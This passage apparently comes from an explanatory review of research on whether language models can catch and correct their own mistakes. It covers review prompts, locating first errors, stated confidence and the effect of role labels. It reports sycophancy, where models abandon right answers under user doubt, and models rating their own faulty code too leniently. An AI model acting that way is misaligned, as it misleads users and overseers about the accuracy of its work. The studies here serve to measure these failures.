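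A wider test also found that the wording of the review instruction matters, but some of its gains were larger. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gave 11 open models five different review instructions on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. On GSM8K, the largest gain was for Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. It corrected 381 wrong answers and changed 44 right answers to wrong ones, 19.1% of those it had right. But 17.4% is surprisingly low for a model that scored 80% on an easier set of school problems in Liu and colleagues' test. Some of the gain may make up for a poor first prompt, as in Self-Refine's word task.

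*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, raises similar doubts about the wider literature. The survey argues that impractical set-ups and unfair evaluations have often made self-correction look better than it is, according to the summary by Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*.

### "Are you sure?"

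Users often prompt a review without meaning to, by doubting an answer. In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, had ten models answer classification questions and then challenged every answer, right or wrong, without giving a reason. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 points on average. (The printed figures for the ten models average out slightly lower, at 44% and 16 points.)

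The wording again made a large difference. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. The second version reveals the user's opinion, and Laban and colleagues interpret the result as sycophancy, a tendency to put agreeing with the user ahead of accuracy.

Yet all ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so they were not changing answers blindly. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points because it had started at 88.4%. In every 100 questions, it changed about nine right answers and between three and four wrong ones, and not all of the wrong ones were changed to the right answer.

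The models in this experiment also had little space for reasoning. Their first responses had a median length of ten words, and replies could not exceed 200 tokens. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested small open models on multiple-choice questions and varied the maximum length of their replies to a challenge. With a limit of 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers but changed 8.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and changed 13.6% to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

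This gain probably overstates the value of the challenge. Lee took the first answer from the model's probabilities for the letters A to D, so the model had not reasoned before answering. The challenge gave it its first chance to reason, and Lee did not test how well it would have done if given 1,024 tokens before its first answer. Liu and colleagues found a small example of the same effect. When GPT-3.5 answered CommonSenseQA without reasoning and then reasoned during the review, it scored 75.92%, the same as when it reasoned first and had no review.

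More room to think also helps little if the model doesn't know the fact. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) collected 81 wrong trivia answers that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again. Asking up to three more times fixed two of them, and starting a new conversation fixed none. Telling the model the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing.

### Answers that are easy to check

The puzzle that Huang and colleagues began with has a simple answer when a problem is easier to check than to solve. Stav and colleagues chose an extreme case, in which the model must set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding such a setting can require a long search, but to check one, the model only has to see whether each clause contains at least one true term.

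They tested five models on these formulas and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. The table converts their results into the share of wrong answers that the review corrected (g) and the share of right answers that it made wrong (f).

| Model | Formulas: g | Formulas: f | Expert questions: g | Expert questions: f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
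| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 0.7% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

(The last row combines two versions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview for the formulas and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the expert questions.)

On the formulas, the models corrected at least half of their errors when reviewing their answers, and they rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. On the expert questions, four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones, yet the accuracy of all five rose slightly. Those four had started with only 9.5% to 16.5% of their answers right, so correcting a small share of the wrong answers could make up for the losses. Many of the original right answers were probably guesses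 that the models replaced with other guesses during review.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that self-review should generally help little, because a model's first answer contains no new information about the right one and rereading it therefore cannot reduce uncertainty. On a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, revision did no better than a fresh attempt for any of five models, while human volunteers improved from 83% to 88% on average under the same conditions. But the logical formulas show a gap in the argument. The question already determines whether an answer is right, but the model lacks the result of working it out, which checking can supply without outside help. Checking will help less if it means solving the problem again, as it often does in a word problem.

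### Whether stronger models repair fewer of their mistakes

Li reports an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which weaker models correct a larger share of their errors than stronger ones. Li had three models each answer 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, then asked them to verify and correct their wrong solutions.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Repaired | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
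| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 6–35% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 20–34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 22–37% |

The paradox depends on DeepSeek's result, which comes from 30 errors. DeepSeek repaired five of them, and three more repairs would have brought its repair rate level with GPT-3.5's. If its true repair rate equaled the combined rate of the other two models, it would still repair five or fewer of 30 errors about 12% of the time.

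Li attributes the difference to "error depth", arguing that strong models make few arithmetic mistakes, so most of their remaining errors are in understanding the problem or in logic, which are harder to repair. The paper reports that calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and only 22% of DeepSeek's. But the models classified their own errors, and no human checked the classifications. The shares for DeepSeek (44%, 33% and 22%) also don't fit 30 errors, though they would fit nine or 27. And Claude repaired a slightly larger share of its mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, even though only 37% of Claude's were calculation errors.

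The idea may still be right, and a simpler version of it needs no classification. The problems a 94%-accurate model gets wrong are probably the hardest in the set, while GPT-3.5 also gets many easier ones wrong. To separate the model's ability from problem difficulty, one would have to compare how well the models repair errors on the same problems.

Li also tested only wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would cause a model to change to wrong ones. DeepSeek's five corrections would raise its overall accuracy only if it made no more than four of its 470 right answers wrong. GPT-3.5's accuracy would still rise if it made up to 44 of its 332 right answers wrong.

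### Tests on newer models

Newer models don't always lose accuracy when they review their own work. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B solved 783 of 1,000 competition problems alone and 788 after self-review. But Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini could not reliably improve their answers by revising them, and neither could the older models in the same study.

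GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 appear to be the strongest models with a published test of how well they review their own answers. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each model write programs for 116 medium and hard programming problems and then review its own programs without running them. They then used hidden tests to determine whether each program worked.

| Model | Passed before review | Repaired | Spoiled | Passed after review |
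|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83 (71.6%) | 21 | 6 | 98 (84.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | 106 (91.4%) |

GPT-5.5's gain from review is large and statistically significant. The model fixed 64% of its faulty programs and broke 7% of its working ones. At those rates, review would stop raising accuracy once about 90% of the programs already worked. Opus 4.7 started above that level. It broke only 2.8% of its working programs, but that cancelled out the three it fixed. Xiang and colleagues did not compare review with a second attempt from scratch, so some of GPT-5.5's gain may come from just having a second try.

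Self-review has helped less on longer, more open-ended tasks. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) graded answers to 1,000 problems in fields from law to mathematics against checklists of about ten items each. Over five rounds of unguided revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, to about 31%, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the prompt listed the items that an answer had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points, to 98.4%. Part of that gain must come from the list itself, since an item can reveal what the answer should contain. Even so, the difference suggests that these models could make most corrections once told what was wrong.

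There appear to be no published tests of prompted self-review on the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Results for older models may not carry over, because developers can now train models to check and revise their work before giving a first answer. This may leave fewer mistakes to find in a later review.

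## Finding a mistake compared with fixing it

Most tests of self-review compare only a model's answers before and after the review, so they don't show whether the model failed to detect an error, locate it or fix it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested locating and fixing errors separately. They concluded that models mainly fail to find their mistakes, and can often fix them when given the location.

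### Locating the first wrong step

Tyen and colleagues built a dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, from 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2 model. It covers five kinds of artificial problem: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, arithmetic, and closing a series of brackets in the right order. Except on the bracket problems, at least three people read each solution and marked only the first wrong step, because later steps may be wrong only as a result of it. The readers had no special expertise but agreed almost perfectly. A program marked most of the bracket problems.

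A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. When PaLM 2 was sorting "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity", it dropped "hypochlorite" from the list in the fourth step, then put it back in the right place in the fifth.

Five models then had to give the number of the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% right when the researchers asked about each step in turn. GPT-3.5-Turbo never reached 15%. Asking for written reasoning about each step lowered GPT-4's overall score to 43.4%. Its score fell from 67.7% to 10.3% on logical deduction but rose from 65.3% to 90.7% on the swapped objects. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each additional check is another chance for a model to raise a false alarm.

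The models were also poor at telling whether the final answer was wrong. The researchers scored them on a measure that combines performance on right and wrong answers. Because 85% of the sampled answers were wrong, a program that called every answer wrong would score 78. GPT-4 scored between 76 and 86 when asked about each step.

### Repair from a known location

To test whether PaLM 2 could repair a mistake, the researchers deleted the first wrong step and everything after it. The model wrote up to eight new versions of that step, a program picked one that differed from the original, and the model finished the solution from there. For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure from randomly chosen steps.

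| Problems | Wrong answers corrected, true location | Wrong answers corrected, random location | Right answers lost, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Knowing the mistake's location increased the number of corrections by a factor of about two or more. But more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong in every row, so "can correct them" somewhat overstates the result. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) add in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that this success is not very surprising, because continuing from correct steps takes the same abilities as solving the problem in the first place. Since the wrong step was deleted, PaLM 2 never had to recognise what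 was wrong with it or avoid building on it.

Some right answers were lost because their solutions also contained a mistake, and the new attempt reached a wrong answer. The break-even condition for a review applies here too. On the swapped objects task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that the procedure would raise accuracy to 68.6% for a model that starts at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% for one that starts at 99%. At these rates, the procedure stops helping once starting accuracy reaches about 87%.

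The researchers also simulated mistake locators of different accuracy. On most of the tasks, once the locator was right about 60–70% of the time, the share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of right answers made wrong. GPT-4 and a small classifier they trained to locate mistakes were both less accurate than that.

### Confidence stated while solving

If a model became less confident whenever it made a mistake, its confidence could be used to locate errors as they happened, with little extra computation. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (Theron, 2026) tested whether this happens in four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the 14.7-billion-parameter Phi-4. After each step of a mathematics problem, the model wrote two percentages, its confidence in that step and its confidence that every step so far was right.

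The models made 15,200 attempts. Theron kept the problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, so that a failure would not just mean the problem was too hard. Claude Opus 5.5, which could see the reference solution but not the confidence figures, then marked the first wrong step in 2,017 attempts. Theron checked 30 of the solutions by hand without seeing these judgments, and 28 of the results matched Claude's.

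At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence that they were still on track ranged from 95.1% for Qwen to 99.9% for Phi-4. Llama's confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of first errors, but also at 4.1% of correct steps at the same depth in other attempts. In the other three models, drops that large occurred at fewer than 2% of errors.

Theron measured how well confidence separated good steps from bad ones with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For one bad step and one good step picked at random, it equals

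P(bad step has lower confidence) + ½ P(both have the same confidence)

A perfect signal scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Every step from the first error onwards counted as off track, so later steps were more likely to be off track, and a rule that used only the step number scored 0.69 to 0.74. To remove this effect, Theron compared steps at the same position. Stated confidence then scored between 0.500 and 0.561, close to chance.

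The figures were also inconsistent. If each step's percentage is its chance of being right given that the earlier steps are right, the on-track figure should be the product of the step figures. For example, three steps at 95% should give an on-track figure of 0.95³, or about 86%. At the first error, Qwen's on-track figure was on average 9.2 points above the product, because the model mostly repeated its confidence in the latest step.

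This result concerns the confidence percentages that a model writes while solving a problem. Theron did not ask the models to judge the same steps in a separate prompt, or measure the uncertainty in their token probabilities. Chakrabarti found that entropy jumps at the first false claim in a run, which suggests that a model's token probabilities may signal an error that its stated confidence does not.

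### Inserting doubt

Theron then tested whether the models would respond to low confidence figures they hadn't produced themselves. The program cut off an attempt just after the wrong step, set both percentages to either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. It did the same after correct steps in other attempts. Half of the continuations used the ordinary prompt, and the other half added an instruction to re-examine earlier steps if the on-track figure was below 50%.

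| Model and prompt | Right answers after a wrong step, 95% tag → 10% tag | Right answers after a correct step, 95% tag → 10% tag | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen, re-examine | 23.0% → 38.0% | 89.8% → 84.0% | 27.7% |
| Llama, ordinary | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% | 56.0% |
| Llama, re-examine | 16.6% → 32.5% | 76.2% → 53.4% | 58.9% |
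| Mistral, ordinary | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% | 67.3% |
| Mistral, re-examine | 6.9% → 9.4% | 69.3% → 58.3% | 81.4% |
| Phi-4, ordinary | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% | 44.6% |
| Phi-4, re-examine | 3.5% → 38.5% | 90.3% → 81.2% | 20.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, the 10% tag raised the recovery rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. After correct steps, it lowered the success rate, with the largest drop (22.8 points) in Llama with the instruction to re-examine. The Phi-4 figures are the least certain because they come from only 25 wrong steps and 18 correct ones.

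The tag made the models reconsider, but it did not help them distinguish wrong steps from correct ones. With the instruction, Llama used phrases such as "wait" or "recalculate" in 92.3% of continuations from wrong steps and 91.7% of those from correct steps. For Phi-4, both figures were 83.5%.

### Why the precision of detection matters

Suppose a checker flags certain steps and the program inserts a 10% tag after each of them. The checker's precision, π, is the share of flagged steps that really are wrong. If the tag raises success by G after a wrong step and lowers it by L after a correct one, the break-even condition for a review carries over, with π as the share of cases that need fixing. The tags help only if

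π > L / (G + L)

This gives the last column of the table. For Llama with the instruction, G is 15.9 points and L is 22.8, so nearly 59% of the flags must be right.

That standard is hard to meet because most steps are correct. If 50 of 1,000 steps are wrong, a checker that flags 80% of the wrong steps and 4% of the correct ones will flag 40 wrong steps and 38 correct ones, for a precision of 51%. That is enough for Qwen and Phi-4 but not for Llama or Mistral. If the checker flags 8% of the correct steps instead, precision falls to 34%, and with the ordinary prompt the tags would lower accuracy in all four models. A signal no better than chance flags the same share of correct and wrong steps, so only 5% of the steps it flags would be wrong.

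False alarms also add up over a long solution. Theron calculates that a checker with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 23% chance of flagging at least one of five correct steps before it reaches an error at the sixth.

### Repair is not easy either

Theron concludes that detection limits self-correction more than repair does. The experiment is better evidence that detection is a limit than that it is the greater one. Even with a 10% tag at exactly the right place, fewer than 40% of each model's continuations reached the right answer. Stating outright which step seemed to contain an error raised the best result to 43.0%, for Phi-4, but Mistral reached only 14.2%.

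The models could solve all of these problems. By Theron's counts, they answered correctly in about 42% to 61% of their usable attempts at them, so starting again might have worked better than continuing from a marked mistake. The comparison is rough because failed attempts come more often from the harder problems. But it fits with the fact that Tyen and colleagues deleted the wrong step in their experiment, while Theron left it in the context.

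All four models were small, and none was a reasoning model. Theron cautions that the results may not apply to larger models or to those trained to backtrack.

### Where an error starts and where it shows

A model that detects a wrong answer may still misidentify the step that caused it. In the train problem from the first section, suppose a model writes 145 − 35 = 111 instead of 110. It then correctly calculates 111 + 20 = 131 and 131 / 2 = 65.5. Half a passenger is impossible, so the model may recheck the division, but that step is correct and would give 65.5 again.

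The originating error is harder to find because the step that contains it can look normal. Later steps that follow correctly from the error agree with it, so a contradiction may appear only much later, or never. To find the origin, the model has to check each step against the problem and the steps before it, without treating the agreement of later steps as support. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) use a prompt to warn the model that a misreading or an unjustified assumption can look fine for several steps, and tell it to stop at the first step it can't justify.

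An earlier study by Samanta and colleagues, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, gives an example. A model was told that a third of a group of fast particles survive long enough to reach a detector, and had to find the speed at which two thirds would. It set up an inequality backwards at step 6 and drew the wrong conclusion at step 10. It first identified step 10 as the error, went back to step 9, and reached the same wrong answer. It then identified step 6 as the error, restarted from step 5 with a different method, and solved the problem.

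*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes a checking method designed to separate the place where an error becomes visible from the place where it was made. It reports that on school mathematics problems the method located 68% to 81% of first errors, depending on the model, and passed 91% to 95% of correct solutions. An existing method located 58% to 78% of first errors and passed 75% to 89% of correct solutions.

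### Models locating their own first error

In the earlier study, Samanta and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on their own wrong solutions. They told each model that its answer was wrong and asked where the first error was. A program then deleted everything from that point on, and the model continued from what remained. When the model had written its reasoning as separate, numbered steps, the remaining text was free of errors in 60–80% of cases. When it had written running text, the figure was 30–45%, because the models tended to choose a point after the first error.

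These percentages depend on an uncertain standard, because the three stronger models that decided where each error began, including GPT-5-mini, agreed unanimously only 51% of the time. A model also succeeds if it goes back too far, since only correct steps remain, though the larger models' choices clustered around the reference step. Restarting from error-free text was two to four times as likely to give a right answer as restarting from faulty text, but the difference was only about five percentage points per attempt.

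The models still had trouble detecting errors when they weren't told which answers were wrong. A single self-check flagged 68.3% of wrong answers, but also 33.1% of right ones. The full procedure then fixed 6.2% of the wrong answers and made 10.9% of the right ones wrong. Requiring nine checks to agree reduced false alarms to 5.4%, but it caught only 34.7% of wrong answers, and the share of right answers the procedure made wrong was still larger than the share of wrong answers it fixed.

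In *Credit Assignment with Resets*, Samanta and colleagues trained a model using its own guesses about where its solutions went wrong. Their method restarts a failed solution just before the step the model identifies as the mistake, samples several continuations, and rewards the successful ones. On programming problems, the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 reached a given pass rate two to three times faster this way than with restarts at random steps, so its guesses must have carried some useful information.

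OLMo-3 still often chose the wrong step to restart from. The solutions averaged about 17 steps, and only about half of its choices fell at or before the step that Claude Opus 4.5 identified as the failure. When they did, at least one of four new continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the model restarted too late. Restarting early enough helped, but all four continuations still failed in most cases. OLMo-3 had also done very little checking, since 98% of the time it replied with only the step number.

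### ProcessBench and stronger models

The usual test for locating first errors is ProcessBench, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. It contains solutions to mathematics problems from four sets, which *GPRM* (2026) lists as GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A model must name the earliest wrong step or conclude that there is none. As *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, the score is the harmonic mean of a, the accuracy on solutions with an error, and b, the accuracy on correct solutions:

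F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that passes every solution has b = 1 but a = 0, so it scores zero, as does a model that flags every solution.

Theron tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 ProcessBench solutions before relying on it as a judge. It located the first error exactly in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and passed 97 of 100 correct ones, for an F1 of about 0.91. Nine of its 15 misses were off by one step. These results are far above GPT-4's 53% on BIG-Bench Mistake, although the problems differ.

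However, the test was easier than checking one's own work. It used only GSM8K and MATH, the two less difficult sets, and other models had written the solutions Opus 5.5 checked, which may affect how readily a model finds fault with them. Opus 5.5 also had the reference solution, which a model solving a new problem lacks. Finding errors can be hard even with a reference solution, as the title of a study of students' work suggests: *LLMs cannot spot math errors, even when allowed to peek into the solution* (2025).

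## The same mistake shown as the model's own or as someone else's

Claude Opus 5.5 reliably located errors in solutions written by other models, but a model may be worse at finding errors in its own work. Comparing how often it catches its own errors and other people's would not settle this, because the errors differ, and a model's own are probably the hardest for it to detect. A controlled experiment places the same error either in the model's own reply or in a message from someone else, and keeps everything else the same. If the model corrects the error in the message but not in its reply, a lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

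### One error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) ran this experiment on 14 open models, none of them in a reasoning mode. In one version, Tsui asks the model for 1 + 1 and begins its reply with "The answer is 3." The model continues from there, and in Tsui's example it ends its turn without correcting the error. In the other version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies that the answer is 2.

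The benchmark has three levels. The easiest consists of 286 trivial questions like this one. The next has 1,313 solutions to school mathematics problems, in which GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning mistake. The hardest has 448 solutions to more difficult mathematics problems, with real mistakes made by language models. At each level, the score is the share of cases in which the model ends up with the right answer. Tsui then defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

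1 − P(right answer | error in own reply) / P(right answer | error in user's message)

The blind spot is 0 for a model that does equally well in both cases and 1 for a model that never recovers from an error in its own reply. On the school problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% of the time when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 0.33.

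Across the 14 models and three levels, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, which means that for every 100 errors the models would have corrected in a user's message, they corrected about 35 in their own replies. The figure is not the share of all errors they left uncorrected.

| Problems | Right answer, error in user's message | Right answer, error in own reply | Right answer, own reply followed by "Wait" |
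|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The results varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own replies, while Qwen3-14B, with its thinking mode off, recovered from 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's average blind spot over the three levels was 41.4%. Four open models had an average blind spot of 62.8% on logical deduction and swapped-object problems from BIG-Bench Mistake.

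The two versions differ in more than who made the error. A model normally responds to a user's message, but its own reply normally ends once it has given a finished answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation, and makes no claim about authorship itself.

### Adding "Wait"

Tsui added "Wait" after the error and let the model continue, which shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. On the school problems, they raised accuracy from 18.3% to 61.1% and 60.2%, respectively. A model can hardly end its turn right after "Wait", and in the texts it learned from, the word often comes before someone reconsiders. Adding "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy from 56.7% to 90.2%, nearly matching the 90.8% of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1.

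Every answer in this benchmark is wrong, so reconsidering is always right. In ordinary use, "Wait" would also follow correct answers, and the results don't show how many of these the model would abandon. Theron's low-confidence tags had a similar purpose and lowered success after correct steps.

### A direction for who is speaking

In a later version of the paper, Tsui looked for the difference inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Let h_own be a model's internal activations at the last token of an error in its own reply, and h_user the activations at the same token in a user's message. The average difference gives a direction in activation space:

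d = average of (h_own − h_user)

Directions calculated from the three levels were similar, so they probably reflect the speaker's role more than the content of the problem. Tsui then subtracted multiples of d while the model processed an error in its own reply, to make its activations more like those for a user's error.

For Llama on the school problems, subtracting 3d raised accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, and subtracting 5d raised it to 31.4%. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect, so d influences whether the model corrects itself. But d explains only part of the gap, since Llama's accuracy was 65.2% when the error was in the user's message. If these activations carried the whole difference, subtracting d once should have closed the gap, but it raised accuracy only to 3.4%.

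The word "Wait" greatly improved both models' answers but barely moved their activations along this direction. It probably works through a different mechanism, such as a learned association between the word and re-examining the problem.

### One claim under five labels

Software that runs a model as an agent labels each piece of text with a role, such as user, tool or system. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how much these labels matter. They inserted a wrong claim, such as "5 × 16 = 96", into the model's written thoughts and later told the model to audit its reasoning and point out any wrong intermediate result.

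In the baseline condition, the claim appeared only in the model's thoughts. In the other four, the program showed it a second time before the audit instruction:

- as a message from the user
- as a message from the user that began with "Wait,"
- as the output of a calculator tool
- in a block labelled "memory" inside a system message, the kind that normally carries a developer's instructions

The claim and the audit instruction were byte-for-byte identical in every condition. Chen and colleagues tested nine models in 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 problems in each combination. They kept only problems on which the model had failed to correct the claim before receiving the audit instruction, so the results don't show how common such failures are.

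The table gives the share of responses that openly identified the claim as wrong, for six of the 12 combinations.

| Model and problems | Thoughts only | User | User, "Wait," | Calculator | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 0% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic puzzles | 0% | 93.3% | 60.0% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 16.7% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
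| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, mathematics | 53.3% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics | 76.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one label produced a statistically significant gain, and the best label added between 23 and 93 percentage points. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B was one of the two exceptions. It already identified the claim in 23 of 30 cases, so it had little room to improve, and its gain of five cases was not significant. In a smaller test, DeepSeek-R1 identified the claim every time under every label. But Qwen3-30B gained 30 points from the memory label even with reasoning on, so reasoning training does not always remove the effect.

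In further tests on Qwen2.5-72B, repeating the claim inside the model's thoughts raised the rate only from 16.7% to 23.3%, so the gain did not come from repetition alone. Three prompts that told the model to distrust or recheck its own work gave rates between 0% and 23.3%. Putting the claim in brackets or a plain tag gave 33% to 40%. A system message with a nonsense word in place of "memory" gave 30%, no better than brackets. This suggests that the system role alone did little for this model and that much of the gain depended on the word "memory".

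### Naming an error and getting the answer right

These rates leave out silent corrections, in which a model works out the right value without mentioning the wrong one. Chen and colleagues checked the two largest open models' final answers on mathematics and found that silent correction was common. In the baseline condition, Llama-3.3-70B never identified the wrong claim, but its final answer was right in 70.0% of cases. Qwen2.5-72B identified the wrong claim in 16.7% of cases and gave the right final answer in 76.7%.

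None of the labels significantly changed the share of correct final answers. With the memory label, Llama identified the error in 86.7% of cases but answered correctly in 56.7%. With the calculator label, it identified the error in 3.3% and answered correctly in 86.7%. With 30 problems per condition, these differences in final accuracy could be due to chance, but they show that pointing out errors more often need not lead to more correct answers. Stating a correction openly is still useful when a person or another program relies on the intermediate steps, because a silent correction leaves the wrong number in the record.

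The audit instruction probably explains the apparent conflict with Tsui's results, in which the error's position changed final accuracy a great deal. Chen and colleagues prompted the model to review its work in every condition, whereas Tsui's models received no such prompt after an error in their own replies. Much of the blind spot may therefore be a failure to start reconsidering.

The four labelled conditions also singled out the claim for the model, so they don't test whether it could find the error among its other steps. Chen and colleagues describe locating the error as a separate and harder problem. They didn't relabel any correct claims, so a model that rejected everything in a memory block would have scored 100%.

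### Ability or habit

A model may leave its own error uncorrected because it cannot detect it, or because it learned in training not to challenge its own text. For inserted errors, both experiments favour the second explanation, since the models could correct or identify the same errors when these appeared to come from elsewhere.

Tsui traces the habit to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contains no words such as "wait", "however" or "hmm". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the median counts per example are 30 and 170, though these examples are also much longer.

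To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning texts containing corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the school problems, its accuracy after an error in its own reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy after an error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%. That drop also shrank the blind spot, but it was much smaller than the gain. Over 98% of the texts were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of rechecking. Chen and colleagues likewise suggest that training rewards models for responding to users and tools, but seldom for rejecting one of their own thoughts. They did not train a model to test this.

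Inserted errors favor the habit explanation, because a model might never have made them itself. Tsui also took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as the minimum share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch, although some of these successes may come from having a second try. For the other 90% or so, lack of ability remains a plausible explanation. Tsui cautions that the 64.5% figure comes from inserted errors and doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

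Neither experiment tested the role change on a model released in 2026.

### Leniency towards a model's own work

A model can also favour its earlier answer when nobody has inserted an error. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it answer again after seeing advice supposedly from another model. It changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when the researchers hid it. The model never changed a visible first choice when the advice agreed with it or contained no answer. These figures include changes to right answers as well as wrong ones, so keeping the first choice was not always a mistake.

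When a model checks its own work, the more serious problem is approving faulty work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code to fix software problems and then rate its correctness. When a model saw its code in a user's message in a new conversation, its ratings separated working code from faulty code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated the code in the same conversation where it had written it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply. The ratings rose most for faulty code.

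More reasoning did not consistently reduce this bias. Telling the model that it had written the code also made little difference, so the bias seems to depend on where the code appears, not on stated authorship. Using a fresh context avoids much of the problem, at least on these short tasks.

But a fresh context can't remove a model's preference for work that resembles its own. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that models better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, but slightly fewer from other families. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that, on questions about medical images, every model tested was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models', after adjusting for how lenient each model was in general.

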